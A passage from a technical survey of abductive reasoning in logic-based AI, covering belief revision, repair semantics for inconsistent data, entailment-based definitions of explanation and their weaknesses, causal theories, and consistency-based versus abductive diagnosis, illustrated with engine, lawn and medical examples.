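| Third | yes | on | uncovered | wet |
| Fourth | yes | off | covered | dry |

The agent initially believes the top row, and so believes that the grass is dry. It then sees that the grass is wet. Rain cannot explain this under the ordinary definition, because "it rained" contradicts the agent's belief that it did not. Under the new account, the agent considers what would follow from accepting rain. In the most plausible rainy situation, the sprinkler is off, the lawn is uncovered and the grass is wet, so rain explains the wet grass. If the agent accepts this explanation, it gives up the beliefs that it did not rain and that the grass is dry, but keeps its beliefs about the sprinkler and the cover.

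The sprinkler explains the wet grass equally well. Rain and sprinkler together explain it too, but less plausibly. Rain on a covered lawn does not explain it, since the grass stays dry in the most plausible situation of that kind. (The link between explanation and observation is weaker here than entailment, which is the subject of a later section.)

The two-step method of Soler-Toscano and Velázquez-Quesada gives the same result. To stop believing that the grass is dry, the agent admits the most plausible situations in which the grass is wet, in addition to those in the top row. The agent is then no longer sure that it did not rain or that the sprinkler was off. When the agent adds rain, only the rainy situation in the second rank remains.

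This account reverses the consistency criterion for anomalies. An explanation of something the agent disbelieves must itself be something the agent disbelieves. Suppose an agent believes that the grass is dry and has no opinion about the sprinkler. "The sprinkler is on" cannot explain why the grass is wet, because the agent's beliefs allow the sprinkler to be on while the grass is dry. The agent could accept this hypothesis without giving up any beliefs, and would go on believing that the grass is dry. The original criterion still applies to novel observations. An agent who has no opinion on whether the grass is wet, but believes that it has not rained, should not accept rain as the explanation.

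The revised beliefs are always consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself, because the AGM theory requires this. But to match the theory fully, the ranking must include every logically possible situation, even one in which the mixture is both rich and lean, so far less is ruled out as impossible. A mechanic with such a ranking might accept `{rich, lean}` by giving up the sentence that forbids it, and could reject it only as very implausible. Somebody also has to supply the ranking, which is much more information than the ordinary definition requires.

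### Data that are already inconsistent

Belief revision starts from beliefs that were consistent before the surprising observation. Large collections of data, however, often already contain errors that contradict one another. The ordinary definition of an explanation then fails, because an inconsistent theory entails every observation and no candidate is consistent with it.

*Why not?* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts abduction to such data. It uses description logics, a family of languages for writing ontologies. A knowledge base in these languages consists of a TBox of general sentences, such as "a glucose level is not both high and low", and an ABox of facts about individuals. ABox abduction looks for facts to add to the ABox so that a missing conclusion follows.

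A repair is a subset of the ABox that is consistent with the TBox and maximal under set inclusion. A conclusion follows under the brave reading if at least one repair entails it, and under the cautious reading, known as AR, if every repair does. An explanation is then a set of facts that makes the observation follow in the chosen sense when added to the ABox, and the definition no longer requires consistency.

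*ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study, gives a medical example. A patient has passed out. A glucose monitor shows a high level and a finger-stick sensor shows a low one, so there are two repairs, each keeping one reading. In the TBox, a high level with an insulin overdose leads to a diabetic coma. Either abnormal level counts as a glycemic crisis, and a crisis with ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood) also leads to a coma. (The rules are only illustrative, since in reality too much insulin lowers glucose.) An overdose explains the coma only in the repair with the high reading, so it is a brave but not a cautious explanation. Ketoacidosis explains the coma whichever sensor is wrong, and a careful doctor would investigate it first.

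To exclude far-fetched answers, Haak and colleagues propose requiring explanations to be conflict-confining, which means that they create no new conflicts. A conflict is a minimal set of facts that contradicts the TBox. If the data are consistent, they contain no conflicts, so the requirement reduces to the old criterion. Haak and colleagues do not always insist on it, because a true explanation may well contradict a false recorded fact. A milder option is to prefer explanations that add as few conflicts as possible.

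Haak and colleagues proved in 2025 that a cautious explanation exists exactly when no repair entails the denial of the observation. The proof resembles the two-line argument about anomalies. If some repair entails the denial, that repair remains a consistent part of the data whatever facts are added, so some repair of the enlarged data contains it, and the observation is false there. Conversely, if no repair entails the denial, the observation itself, added as a fact, is a cautious explanation. A single mistaken record that the patient is awake could therefore block every cautious explanation of the coma, even if other records contradict it.

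Brave explanations are much easier to find. According to the 2025 paper, one always exists, because the observation can serve as its own explanation. The 2026 study adds the condition that the observation must not contradict the TBox by itself. Both papers also restrict the vocabulary, which can rule out such trivial explanations.

The regular shape of the explanations is lost as well. An example from the 2026 study carries over directly to the engine. Suppose the ABox already contains some unrelated contradiction, and the observation is `overheating`, read cautiously:

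- `{lean}` explains it, because every repair keeps the lean mixture.
- `{lean, rich}` does not, because some repairs now keep `rich` instead of `lean`, and nothing in them leads to overheating.
- `{lean, rich, low_oil}` explains it again, because every repair keeps the low oil.

With consistent data, removing one hypothesis at a time is enough to check that an explanation has no superfluous part. That check can fail here, because removing `low_oil` leaves a set that is not an explanation, but removing `rich` as well gives an explanation again. This makes some of the computations harder, and a later section covers their complexity.

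A conclusion can be missing because facts are absent or because recorded facts block it. Repair-based abduction adds facts, while other researchers have explained blocked conclusions by identifying facts that one would have to remove. According to *The More the Merrier* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026), nobody has yet studied explanations that combine adding and removing facts under repair semantics. Belief revision combines them, but it relies on a plausibility ranking that a database of contradictory readings does not provide.

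### Possible but implausible explanations

Boutilier and Becher show that an explanation can meet the formal requirements and still be a poor one. In their example, wet grass is explained by the explosion of a tanker truck full of milk in front of the yard. If the theory contains the rule that such an explosion wets the grass, the explosion passes the tests of consistency and entailment, just as the sprinkler does.

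One could exclude the explosion by adding to the theory that no truck exploded. But if a truck did explode, the explosion would be inconsistent with the theory and so could not count as an explanation under the ordinary definition. The consistency test only separates possible candidates from impossible ones. A mechanic who knows that low water is twice as common as low oil cannot express this through the test, because both are possible.

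## Explanatory power as logical entailment

An explanation must be consistent with the theory and, together with the theory, entail the observation. A program can check for entailment, but some sentences that meet this condition explain nothing, and others state an effect of the observed fact rather than its cause.

### The three conditions

Molick and Belle take three conditions from Aliseda's work and group them under the name "explainability". For a theory T, an observation M and a candidate φ, they are:

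- T ⊭ M: the theory alone does not entail the observation.
- φ ⊭ M: the candidate alone does not entail it.
- T ∪ {φ} ⊨ M: the two together do.

Let T be the single rule `low_oil → overheating`, M be `overheating` and φ be `low_oil`. Together, the rule and `low_oil` entail that the engine is overheating, but neither entails it alone.

The condition T ⊭ M ensures that the candidate contributes to the entailment of M. Without it, any consistent candidate explains an observation that the theory already entails, as the rich mixture did when the mechanic stored the overheating as a fact. *Computing Abduction in Semantic Tableaux* (Aliseda, 1998) notes that authors do not always state this condition, and that some treat it as a precondition of the problem. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (Eliano, 2026) requires it for both novel and anomalous observations, because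 a fact that the theory entails is not surprising and gives no reason to look for an explanation.

The condition φ ⊭ M ensures that the theory contributes to the explanation. Without it, the observation would count as its own explanation. In an example from Aliseda, the theory says that the lawn is wet if the sprinklers are on and wet if it rains. Her list of formulas that would account for a wet lawn includes the sprinklers, the rain, "the lawn is wet", which she calls the trivial solution, and "the sprinklers are on and the lawn is wet", which combines a good explanation with the observation itself. The condition rejects the last two because each entails the observation without the theory.

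However, the same condition can rule out a good explanation. Suppose the theory contains no rule about oil, and the mechanic proposes that the oil is low and that low oil makes engines overheat. This proposal entails overheating without the theory, so it fails the condition. If the rule were already in the theory, "the oil is low" would meet the condition. Whether the mechanic has an explanation therefore depends on whether the rule is in the theory or in the proposal. Eiter and Gottlob's definition avoids this problem because a set of atoms from H cannot entail an observed atom by itself unless that atom is also in H.

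Without the remaining condition, T ∪ {φ} ⊨ M, a flat tyre would count as explaining overheating, and `{rich}` would count as explaining both symptoms of the original problem, although it accounts only for the fuel consumption. Thagard and Shelley (1997), in *Abductive reasoning*, object to requiring that an explanation cover all the data. Doctors have to make diagnoses while some symptoms still puzzle them, and Newtonian mechanics was a great theory even though it could not explain a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit. Putting only some of the observations in M would meet this objection without giving up entailment, but somebody would then have to decide which observations to leave out, and the definition gives no criterion for deciding.

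### An empty sentence that passes every test

Consider the sentence "if the theory is true, then the observation is true", written T → M, where T stands for all the theory's sentences joined by "and". It is true in every situation in which M is true or some part of T is false. Suppose that T does not entail M. The sentence then fares as follows:

1. Together with T, it always entails M, because M is true in any situation in which both T and T → M are true.
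2. It is consistent with T unless T entails ¬M. The situations in which T and T → M are both true are exactly those in which T and M are both true.
3. It does not entail M by itself, provided that T and M are both false in some situation. In that situation T → M is true and M is not.

In the engine problem, T and M are both false when the engine is cool and the mixture is both rich and lean. T also does not entail ¬M. The sentence therefore meets all the conditions.

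*Abduction as Deductive Saturation* proves the same two provisos in a formal proof system. It also proves that whenever any explanation satisfies them, the empty explanation T → M does too, which makes them useless as a defence against it. If φ together with T entails M, then φ by itself entails T → M, because whenever φ is true, either T is false or M is true. So if T → M entailed M by itself, φ would too, and if T → M contradicted T, φ would too.

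When the provisos fail, there is no nontrivial explanation. Suppose the mechanic knows only that the oil or the water is low (T), and then observes that the oil is not low (M). T is true in every situation in which M is false, so T → M is equivalent to M. Every candidate that entails M together with T therefore also entails M on its own.

The sentence explains nothing because, given the theory, it is equivalent to the observation. A mechanic who adopts it ends up with the same beliefs as if they had just recorded the overheating, and learns nothing about the oil, the water or the mixture. The condition φ ⊭ M does not exclude the sentence because it requires only that φ not entail M without the theory.

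When the theory is small, T → M can look like an ordinary sentence. The rule `low_oil → overheating` is false only when the oil is low and the engine is not overheating. So "the rule is false or the engine is overheating" amounts to "the oil is low or the engine is overheating", the sentence that got around the condition φ ⊭ M in an earlier section. For Aliseda's lawn, T → M amounts to "the sprinklers are on, or it is raining, or the lawn is wet".

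One response is to ban T → M as an explanation. According to the slides *Abductive reasoning with explicit justification*, Aliseda's 2006 book does this when it asks for the weakest explanation other than T → M (a later section covers weakest explanations). But other sentences explain just as little. For example, "the oil is low or the engine is overheating" is not equivalent to T → M, yet it is equivalent to `overheating` given the full engine theory.

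A more general response requires that an explanation go beyond the observation, so that T and M together do not entail φ. This rejects every restatement, but it is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Suppose the theory also includes the rule that only a rich mixture raises fuel consumption. Then `rich` follows from the observation `high_fuel`, and the requirement rejects the only correct explanation. It also wrongly accepts "if the theory is true then the observation is true, and today is Tuesday", because the observation does not imply that today is Tuesday.

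Restricting the language works better if the restriction excludes the observation. Aliseda allows only literals and their conjunctions or disjunctions, built from atoms that occur in the theory or the observation. These limits alone still admit "the sprinklers are on, or it is raining, or the lawn is wet", a disjunction of three such atoms. Leaving `wet` out of the permitted vocabulary rules this sentence out. *Why Not? Explaining Missing Entailments with Evee* (2023) describes a tool for ontologies in which the user specifies the vocabulary, since without restrictions the observation itself is a hypothesis.

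A sentence in the restricted vocabulary can still be equivalent to the observation, but only if the theory makes it so. For example, if the theory includes the rule that the lawn is wet exactly when the sprinklers are on or it is raining, then "the sprinklers are on or it is raining" is equivalent to "the lawn is wet". Unlike T → M, this sentence about sprinklers and rain gives information about the causes.

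### Irrelevant additions

Suppose a medical theory says that hepatitis causes jaundice. Hepatitis then explains a patient's jaundice, and so does hepatitis with migraine. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the theory and the pair together still entail jaundice, and neither entails it alone. If the list of possible hypotheses also contains twenty unrelated complaints that can all occur together, hepatitis combined with any selection of them, including none, is an explanation. That makes 2²⁰ explanations, or about a million.

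The usual remedy, covered in a later section, is to remove unnecessary hypotheses from the explanation. Aliseda builds a version of this into her search. She calls a literal a partial explanation if it closes some but not all of the tableau's open branches, and she forms conjunctions only from partial explanations. Hepatitis closes all the branches by itself and migraine closes none, so the search never combines them. When the mechanic has observed only overheating, low oil and low water are each a complete explanation, so the search doesn't combine them either, even though both may be low.

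Removing superfluous hypotheses does not eliminate every irrelevant explanation. A standard example in philosophy is a man who takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Thagard and Shelley say that subset-minimality rules out the pills as an explanation, but that depends on how the problem is stated. If the theory includes the facts that he is a man and that men do not become pregnant, it already entails the observation, so the only minimal explanation is the empty set. If "he is a man" is instead a hypothesis, each of the two hypotheses, being a man and taking the pills, entails the observation on its own. Minimality then rules out the pair but keeps `{pills}` as an explanation.

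A single hypothesis can also contain an irrelevant addition. Suppose someone defines the atom `hep_mig` as "hepatitis and migraine" and adds it to the list of hypotheses. The set `{hep_mig}` explains the jaundice and has no superfluous member. Rejecting it requires comparing what the hypotheses imply, since `hep_mig` implies `hepatitis` but not the reverse.

Definitions based on causation also need a separate condition to rule out explanations that cite more causes than necessary. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either throw alone would shatter it. The definition rules out "Suzy threw and Billy threw" as an explanation of the shattering only because it includes a minimality condition.

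### Hempel's model, the flagpole and the child's age

The idea that explanation is a kind of deduction was already familiar from the philosophy of science. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed what became known as the deductive-nomological model, in which an explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises state general laws and particular facts, and its conclusion describes the phenomenon to be explained. In the engine example, the law is that low oil causes overheating, the fact is that the oil is low, and the phenomenon is the overheating.

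These three parts correspond to T, φ and M. *Abduction as Deductive Saturation* traces its own conditions on φ to Hempel's requirements, and Aliseda says that the standard logical model of abduction parallels Hempel's. Abduction provides only what Hempel called potential explanations, which meet the logical criteria but must still be tested for truth. It also works in the other direction, from the laws and the phenomenon to the missing fact. Neither difference changes the link between the premises and the conclusion, so objections to that link in Hempel's model apply to abduction too.

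Thagard and Shelley raise two objections to Konolige's definition of abduction, which also treats explanation as deduction. The first is that many good explanations are not deductions, which the next section discusses. The second is that some deductions are not explanations, as in their example of a flagpole and its shadow.

Suppose the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, so that a vertical pole on flat ground casts a shadow as long as the pole is high. The theory consists of the geometry and the position of the sun. The observation is that the pole is 10 metres high, and the candidate explanation is that its shadow is 10 metres long. The theory and the candidate together entail the observation, though neither does alone. The candidate is also consistent with the theory and contains nothing superfluous. It therefore passes every test, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres high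 because of its shadow.

Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height is just as valid as deducing the height from the shadow, but only the first deduction is an explanation, because the pole blocks the light. The conditions give the same result in both directions, so they cannot distinguish an explanation from a mere calculation.

In Levesque's simpler example, someone knows that a child is three or four years old and then learns that the child is not yet four. It follows that the child is three. "Not yet four" passes the three conditions and gives a reason to believe that the child is three, but it does not explain why the child is three, as the date of birth would.

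*Abduction as Deductive Saturation* treats an argument of exactly this form as a success. Given "p or q" as the theory and q as the observation, it rejects the empty sentence T → M, here equivalent to "not p, or q". It recommends "not p" as a better explanation because q then follows by a familiar pattern of inference. This is Levesque's example if p is "the child is four" and q is "the child is three". "Not p" is certainly more informative than the empty sentence, but being able to derive q by a familiar pattern only makes "not p" a good premise. Anyone who accepts the recommendation is using "explanation" to mean a reason for believing something, which is a weaker notion than a mechanic or a doctor usually has in mind.

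### Putting causes into the theory

The usual reply is that the definition needs causation. Thagard and Shelley quote Konolige's division into causes and effects, under which only causes may appear in an explanation and only effects need explaining. If the height is a cause and the shadow is an effect, the shadow cannot explain the height. The theory can keep its equation relating the two, so a surveyor can still calculate the height from the shadow.

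One could instead put the direction into the rules by writing only `pole_10 → shadow_10` and not its converse. The shadow then no longer entails the height. But in ordinary logic the arrow is not causal, because `low_oil → overheating` is equivalent to `¬overheating → ¬low_oil`. Suppose the mechanic finds that the oil is not low and asks why. "The engine is not overheating" meets all three conditions, even though the absence of overheating does not cause the oil level to be adequate.

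To prevent this, the hypotheses and observations must also be atoms, and the theory must be a Horn theory. The theory can include prohibitions such as `¬rich ∨ ¬lean`, because they can exclude a candidate but cannot help a consistent one entail an atom. Every derivation of an observed atom then runs from the "if" part of a rule to its "then" part, so it runs from causes to effects if the author wrote every rule from cause to effect.

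As a result, the surveyor can no longer deduce the height from the shadow, and must instead treat the shadow as an observation and look for a height that explains it. If the list includes every possible height, each with a rule giving the shadow it casts, only 10 metres explains a 10-metre shadow, but that height is now supposed rather than deduced. The author also has to give up sentences such as "the oil or the water is low", which are not Horn clauses but may be all that anyone knows.

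When explanation is defined as entailment, a single rule in the wrong direction can produce a wrong explanation. *Symbolic Causal Networks* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1994) describes a database that infers rain merely from an observation that the sprinkler is on. Two rules are enough for this inference: `sprinkler → wet`, which goes from cause to effect, and `wet → rain`, which goes from evidence to its likely cause. Each looks reasonable as a rule of thumb, but together they make the sprinkler an explanation of the rain.

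The database is logically consistent, but Darwiche and Pearl call it causally inconsistent, meaning that it supports changes of belief that conflict with people's beliefs about what influences what. To fix this, they represent the causal structure separately, define when a database agrees with it, and give a method for building databases that are guaranteed to agree. The user then has to supply the causal structure as well as the sentences.

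Alexander Bochman's logic of causality changes the explanation relation itself. The underlying idea goes back to Aristotle. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) starts from his view that a scientific explanation is a deduction from causally fundamental facts, which means that only some valid deductions are explanations. For example, rain shows that it is cloudy but does not explain why it is cloudy.

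*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) describes Bochman's causal theories, which are sets of rules written with a double arrow, such as `low_oil ⇒ overheating`. Bochman builds a relation of explainability from these rules. The example rule does not yield its contrapositive, `¬overheating ⇒ ¬low_oil`, so the cool engine no longer explains the full oil. Similarly, `pole_10 ⇒ shadow_10` does not allow the shadow to explain the pole.

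*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026), a second paper with the same main title, adds that explanations must start from external premises, which are facts whose explanations lie outside the theory's scope. If low oil is an external premise and overheating is not, overheating cannot explain itself. Abductive logic programs already have this structure, with the abducibles as the external premises. The paper cites Rückschloß and Weitkämper's argument that this makes these programs a natural way to represent causal knowledge when there is no uncertainty.

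External premises matter most when causes form a loop. Suppose low water causes overheating and overheating boils off the water. Under one interpretation of such rules, a fact holds exactly when the "if" part of one of its rules holds. Low water and overheating can then explain each other, with nothing to start the process. Requiring explanations to originate from external premises excludes this circularity, because neither fact is an external premise. A leak, as an external premise, would explain both.

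Bochman's approach still depends on someone knowing what causes what. The situations don't determine this, just as they don't determine the choice of hypotheses in Levesque's argument. Causal rules also need to be supplemented with ordinary entailment, because rain is good evidence of clouds even though it doesn't cause them. These requirements seem reasonable for a diagnostic system that an engineer writes from scratch. They are much more demanding for a large existing theory that records what follows from what without recording why.

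### What restricting the hypotheses achieves

A list of possible causes fully answers the objection about self-explanation, provided that nobody puts the observation on it, openly or under another name.

The list also excludes the flagpole's shadow and "not yet four", but only because its author already knows that these are not causes. The logic does not distinguish them from acceptable hypotheses. The objection that entailment is not explanation therefore still applies to the definition, even though a careful author can exclude such hypotheses from a particular problem.

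The same list may also not suit the next problem. Thagard and Shelley point out that causes are often effects themselves. For example, a suspect's hatred of the victim may explain the murder, which in turn explains the fingerprints on the weapon. In the garage, low water is a hypothesis when the mechanic asks about the overheating, but it is the observation when the mechanic asks why the water is low.

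Suppose the theory also contains the rule of thumb `low_water → leak`, and the mechanic finds a leak. If `low_water` is still on the list, low water counts as an explanation of the leak under the definition. Dividing facts into causes and effects does not rule this out, because low water is a cause, though not of the leak. Causal rules handle this better because they give a direction to each connection between two facts.

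Neither remedy rules out irrelevant additions. Migraine has to be on the doctor's list because it explains headaches, and the rule that migraine causes headaches already runs in the right direction. Hepatitis with migraine therefore still counts as an explanation of jaundice until someone compares it with hepatitis alone.

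## Explanations that do not entail the observation

A sprinkler left on overnight explains why the grass is wet, but it does not guarantee wet grass, because somebody may have covered the lawn or the water pressure may have dropped. In an example Boutilier and Becher take from Hempel, Jim's close contact with a brother who has measles explains why Jim caught it, although contact does not always lead to infection. Under the definition used so far, neither counts as an explanation unless the theory contains a rule with no exceptions.

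One could keep the definition by treating such explanations as abbreviations. The full explanation of the wet grass would be that the sprinkler was on, the lawn was uncovered, the water main was intact, and so on. Boutilier and Becher reply that one would then have to know that every exception is absent, which is called the qualification problem. Often nobody can even list the exceptions, and some events appear to be partly random. The alternative is to accept a weaker link between explanation and observation.

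### Making the observation possible

The weakest link in common use comes from work on faulty devices. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a system description SD, a finite list of components and a set of observations OBS. For each component c, the atom `ab(c)` means that c is abnormal, or broken. The description says what each component does if it is not abnormal. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is normal, at least one must be broken. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which the following sentences are consistent:

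`SD ∪ OBS ∪ {ab(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬ab(c) : c not in Δ}`

In words, the observations could have occurred if exactly the components in Δ were broken, and no proper subset of Δ has this property. In this approach, called consistency-based diagnosis, the observations are premises, and nothing has to entail them.

Boutilier and Becher give the example of a circuit that has only a plug and a bulb. The light is always exactly one of bright, dim or dark. The description of normal behaviour is `¬ab(bulb) ∧ ¬ab(plug) → bright`, where ∧ means "and". If the light is dim, the two components cannot both be normal, and the diagnoses are `{bulb}` and `{plug}`. Neither entails that the light is dim, since the theory does not describe how broken components behave. Each is also consistent with a dark light, or even a bright one. Because an abductive diagnosis must entail the observation, there is no abductive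 diagnosis in this example.

Now add a rule about faults: if the bulb and the plug are both broken, the light is dark. The two methods then give these answers:

| Observation | Consistency-based diagnoses | Abductive diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | nothing broken | nothing broken |
| Dim | bulb alone; plug alone | none |
| Dark | bulb alone; plug alone | bulb and plug together |

The last row looks odd in both columns. The consistency-based method attributes the darkness to a single component, although the theory has no rule by which a single fault makes the light dark. The abductive method requires a double fault because the theory provides no other way to derive darkness. If we add the rule that a broken plug always leaves the light dark, the broken plug alone becomes the minimal abductive diagnosis of darkness and is no longer a consistency-based diagnosis of dimness.

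In a larger circuit, many more candidates pass the weaker test than the stronger one. Reiter uses the five-gate adder from an earlier section, with the same inputs and the same two wrong outputs, but describes only how working gates behave. There are three diagnoses. In the first, one exclusive-or gate, X1, is broken, since both errors follow if it outputs 0 instead of 1. In the other two, the second exclusive-or gate is broken together with either the or-gate or one of the and-gates. Since nothing restricts what a broken gate does, adding more broken gates to a diagnosis never causes a contradiction. Of the 32 combinations of working and broken gates, 22 are therefore consistent with the outputs. In Brachman and Levesque's version, which also describes how some broken gates behave, only eight combinations entail the outputs.

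Reiter also proved that the observations, the system description and the assumption that all components outside Δ are normal together entail that every component in Δ is broken. Otherwise, one could consistently treat some member of Δ as normal, and a smaller set would have sufficed. In *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, Poole points out that abductive diagnoses entail the observations, whereas in the consistency-based method the observations entail that one of the diagnoses holds.

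*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends Reiter's theory to other types of system and other forms of diagnosis, but still tests hypotheses for consistency.

### Models of normal behaviour and models of faults

The choice of method depends largely on what people know about the system. Poole compares the methods using two batteries in series. A normal battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, and the pair gives 1.456. If the first battery is normal, the second supplies at most 0.256 volts, so it is broken. Likewise, if the second is normal, the first is broken. The consistency-based method therefore returns two diagnoses, one for each battery, without any information about how batteries fail. This is useful for a new device, whose designers know how it should work but have not yet seen it break.

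The same example is a problem for abduction, because "this battery is normal" entails a range of voltages, not a particular reading. Poole therefore includes each battery's voltage in the hypothesis. One may assume that the first battery is normal and producing 1.3 volts, and that the second is broken and producing 0.156 volts. Together these assumptions entail the reading, but so do infinitely many others with different pairs of voltages, which Poole groups into three classes according to which batteries are broken.

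Abduction gains the advantage when people know what each fault does. Suppose a flat battery gives between 0.3 and 1.2 volts, a shorted one gives zero, and the pair now reads 1.517 volts. Abduction can explain this reading by one shorted battery and one normal one, or by two flat ones. The consistency-based method identifies specific faults only if the user adds that every battery is normal, flat or shorted. Even then, a program that assumes batteries are normal wherever it can will miss the case in which both are flat. Poole concludes that the program must instead assume that each fault is absent.

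Suppose someone finds a few undersized batteries, giving 0.5 to 0.8 volts, in the stock. For abduction, the user adds one hypothesis and one rule, but for the consistency-based method, the user has to find and rewrite the sentences that the discovery has made false, including the supposedly complete list of faults.

The methods also fail differently when nobody has anticipated an observation. Abduction returns no diagnosis, which reveals that the theory is inadequate but is little help to a technician who could have used a list of suspect components. In the consistency-based method, an observation that contradicts nothing has no effect on the diagnosis. Poole and Mackworth add that abduction can diagnose systems that have no normal behaviour, such as a student whose answers a tutoring program has to interpret.

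Abductive and consistency-based diagnosis coincide if the model is detailed enough. Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, calls a model fully predictive if, given the inputs and the state of every component, it predicts an exact value for every observable quantity. An exact prediction is consistent with an observation only if the observation includes the predicted value, and in that case the prediction also implies the observation.

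Most models are less exact. In an example from Theseider Dupré, a failing pump reduces the flow into a tank, and a control system responds by reducing the flow out. A model that records only whether each flow is above or below normal does not determine how the level will change. The pump fault is therefore consistent with every later trend in the level but entails none of them. Adding the hypothesis that the outflow has fallen by more than the inflow restores entailment. This hypothesis also adds information to the explanation, because it means that the control system is compensating for the fault.

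Other additions of this kind are less informative. Theseider Dupré describes a proposal by Jerry Hobbs and colleagues for explaining why something is lubricating oil when the assumptions entail only that it is a fluid. The proposal adds an assumable atom `etc` and a sentence stating that a thing is lubricating oil exactly when it is a fluid and `etc` holds of it. With `etc` assumed, the assumptions entail that the thing is lubricating oil. But for anything already known to be a fluid, `etc` is equivalent to the observation, so on its own it is no more informative than the empty sentence T → M of the previous section.

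### Deducing the causes from a closed theory

If one applies the consistency-based method to the engine theory as it stands, it finds nothing wrong with the car. High fuel consumption and overheating are both consistent with a rich mixture being absent, a lean mixture being absent, and the oil and water being full. The rules run from faults to symptoms, and none of them says that a symptom needs a fault. One can supply the missing direction by closing the theory, which means adding that the listed causes of each symptom are the only ones:

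- `high_fuel → rich`
- `overheating → lean ∨ low_oil ∨ low_water`

The mechanic can now deduce the causes from the symptoms:

1. High fuel consumption gives `rich`.
2. The mixture is not both rich and lean, so it is not lean.
3. Overheating then gives `low_oil ∨ low_water`.

The result, a rich mixture together with low oil or low water, covers exactly the three explanations that abduction found from the original theory. Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso (1991), in *On the Relationship between Abduction and Deduction*, proved that this agreement holds for a large class of theories. They close a theory by predicate completion, a standard operation on logic programs that turns the rules for a predicate into a definition of it. They complete only the predicates that are not abducible, because completing the abducible ones would settle whether each hypothesis is true. Konolige (1992), in *Abduction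 Vs. Closure In Causal Theories*, found a similarly close connection for theories that state causes and effects.

Teusink (1996), in *Three-valued completion for abductive logic programs*, restates the result with an example. A bird flies unless it is abnormal, and penguins and ostriches are abnormal. Completing the program adds that nothing else flies and nothing else is abnormal. If a bird called Tweety is observed not to fly, it follows that Tweety is a penguin or an ostrich. Teusink calls this disjunction the full explanation, meaning the most specific statement about the abducibles that follows from the completed program and the observation. "Tweety is a penguin" is an ordinary explanation.

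Every ordinary explanation implies the full one. Given the completed program, an ordinary explanation entails the observation, which in turn entails the full explanation, so the first implies the last. This implication contains only abducible predicates, which the completed program leaves open, so it also holds without the program.

Console and colleagues restricted their theorem to programs in which no predicate depends on itself, because they considered a fact useless as an explanation of itself. Teusink drops the restriction and instead requires the full explanation to be consistent with the completed program.

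Closing a theory is risky because the closed theory is false if its list of causes is incomplete. Suppose a stuck thermostat is the real cause of the overheating, but the theory lists only low oil and low water. In the original theory these are suppositions, and the mechanic may well doubt both. The closed theory entails that at least one of them is true. If the mechanic then finds that the oil and water are both full, the original theory has no explanation left, while the closed theory contradicts the evidence. Poole regrets that consistency-based diagnosis with faults requires such claims of complete knowledge, since they are usually false. But anyone who treats a list of abductive explanations as complete implicitly makes the same claim.

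### Theories with defaults

Many useful rules have exceptions, so Theorist treats them as defaults, which it drops when something contradicts them. An extension consists of everything that follows from a set of facts together with as many defaults as can consistently be added. If defaults conflict, there are several extensions, depending on which defaults are dropped.

An explanation can then succeed in either of two senses. It is credulous if, after one adds it to the facts, the observation holds in at least one extension. It is sceptical if the observation holds in all of them. (The brave and cautious explanations of an earlier section make the same distinction, with repairs of inconsistent data in place of extensions.)

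An example adapted from Boutilier and Becher shows how much credulous and sceptical explanations can differ. By default, adults have jobs and university students do not. If we suppose that a certain adult is a university student, the defaults conflict and give two extensions, one in which the person has a job and one in which the person does not. "This person is a student" is therefore a credulous explanation of being unemployed and also of being employed, but a sceptical explanation of neither.

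Theorist uses the credulous definition, so Boutilier and Becher add a sceptical version, which they call predictive. They also consider Gerhard Brewka's version of Theorist, which adds priorities among defaults. If the default about students outranks the one about adults, because students are the more specific group, only the extension in which the student is unemployed remains. Being a student then explains being unemployed in both senses, and no longer explains having a job. Boutilier and Becher proved that adding priorities never removes a sceptical explanation, although it can create new ones.

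The same distinction exists in logic programming, where a program that uses "not" may have several intended models. Wernhard's *Abduction in Logic Programming as Second-Order Quantifier Elimination* calls an explanation sceptical if the program and the explanation entail the observation, and credulous if they are merely consistent with it, which is all that Reiter's diagnoses require. The two versions coincide under the well-founded semantics, which gives every such program exactly one model.

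*Semantics and Complexity of Abduction from Default Theories* (Eiter, Gottlob and Leone, 1997) associates the credulous version with diagnosis and the sceptical one with planning. In diagnosis the symptom has already occurred, so it can be enough to show how it might have come about. In planning, the "observation" is a goal not yet reached, and the "explanation" is a set of actions that should achieve it however the conflicts between defaults are resolved. For example, a gardener wants wet grass, and the defaults are that sprinklers wet the grass and that covered grass stays dry. If the lawn is covered, turning on the sprinkler is a credulous explanation of wet grass but a poor plan for getting it, because the grass stays dry if the second default prevails.

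This advice is sensible, but diagnosis often leads to action too. A doctor about to operate has reason to want more than a credulous explanation, particularly when the same hypothesis would also have explained the absence of the symptom.

### Making the observation expected

Boutilier and Becher's own account lies between entailment and mere possibility. It uses the plausibility ranking of situations from the section on consistency. The conditional A ⇒ B means that B is true in all the most plausible situations in which A is true, so that an agent who came to believe A would also believe B. A predictive explanation A of an observation B has to meet three conditions:

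- The agent believes both A and B, disbelieves both, or has no opinion on either.
- A ⇒ B: accepting the explanation would lead the agent to accept the observation.
- ¬B ⇒ ¬A: if the observation had been absent, the agent would have rejected the explanation.

Only one of the two conditionals needs checking in each case. If the agent already believes A and B, the one to check is ¬B ⇒ ¬A, because A ⇒ B holds trivially between any two beliefs. In the other cases, checking A ⇒ B is enough.

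On this account, a further fact can defeat an explanation. In the earlier lawn example, rain explains wet grass, but rain on a covered lawn does not. The conditionals `rain ⇒ wet` and `rain ∧ covered ⇒ ¬wet` are compatible because the lawn is uncovered in the most plausible rainy situations. Entailment does not allow such exceptions because it is monotonic.

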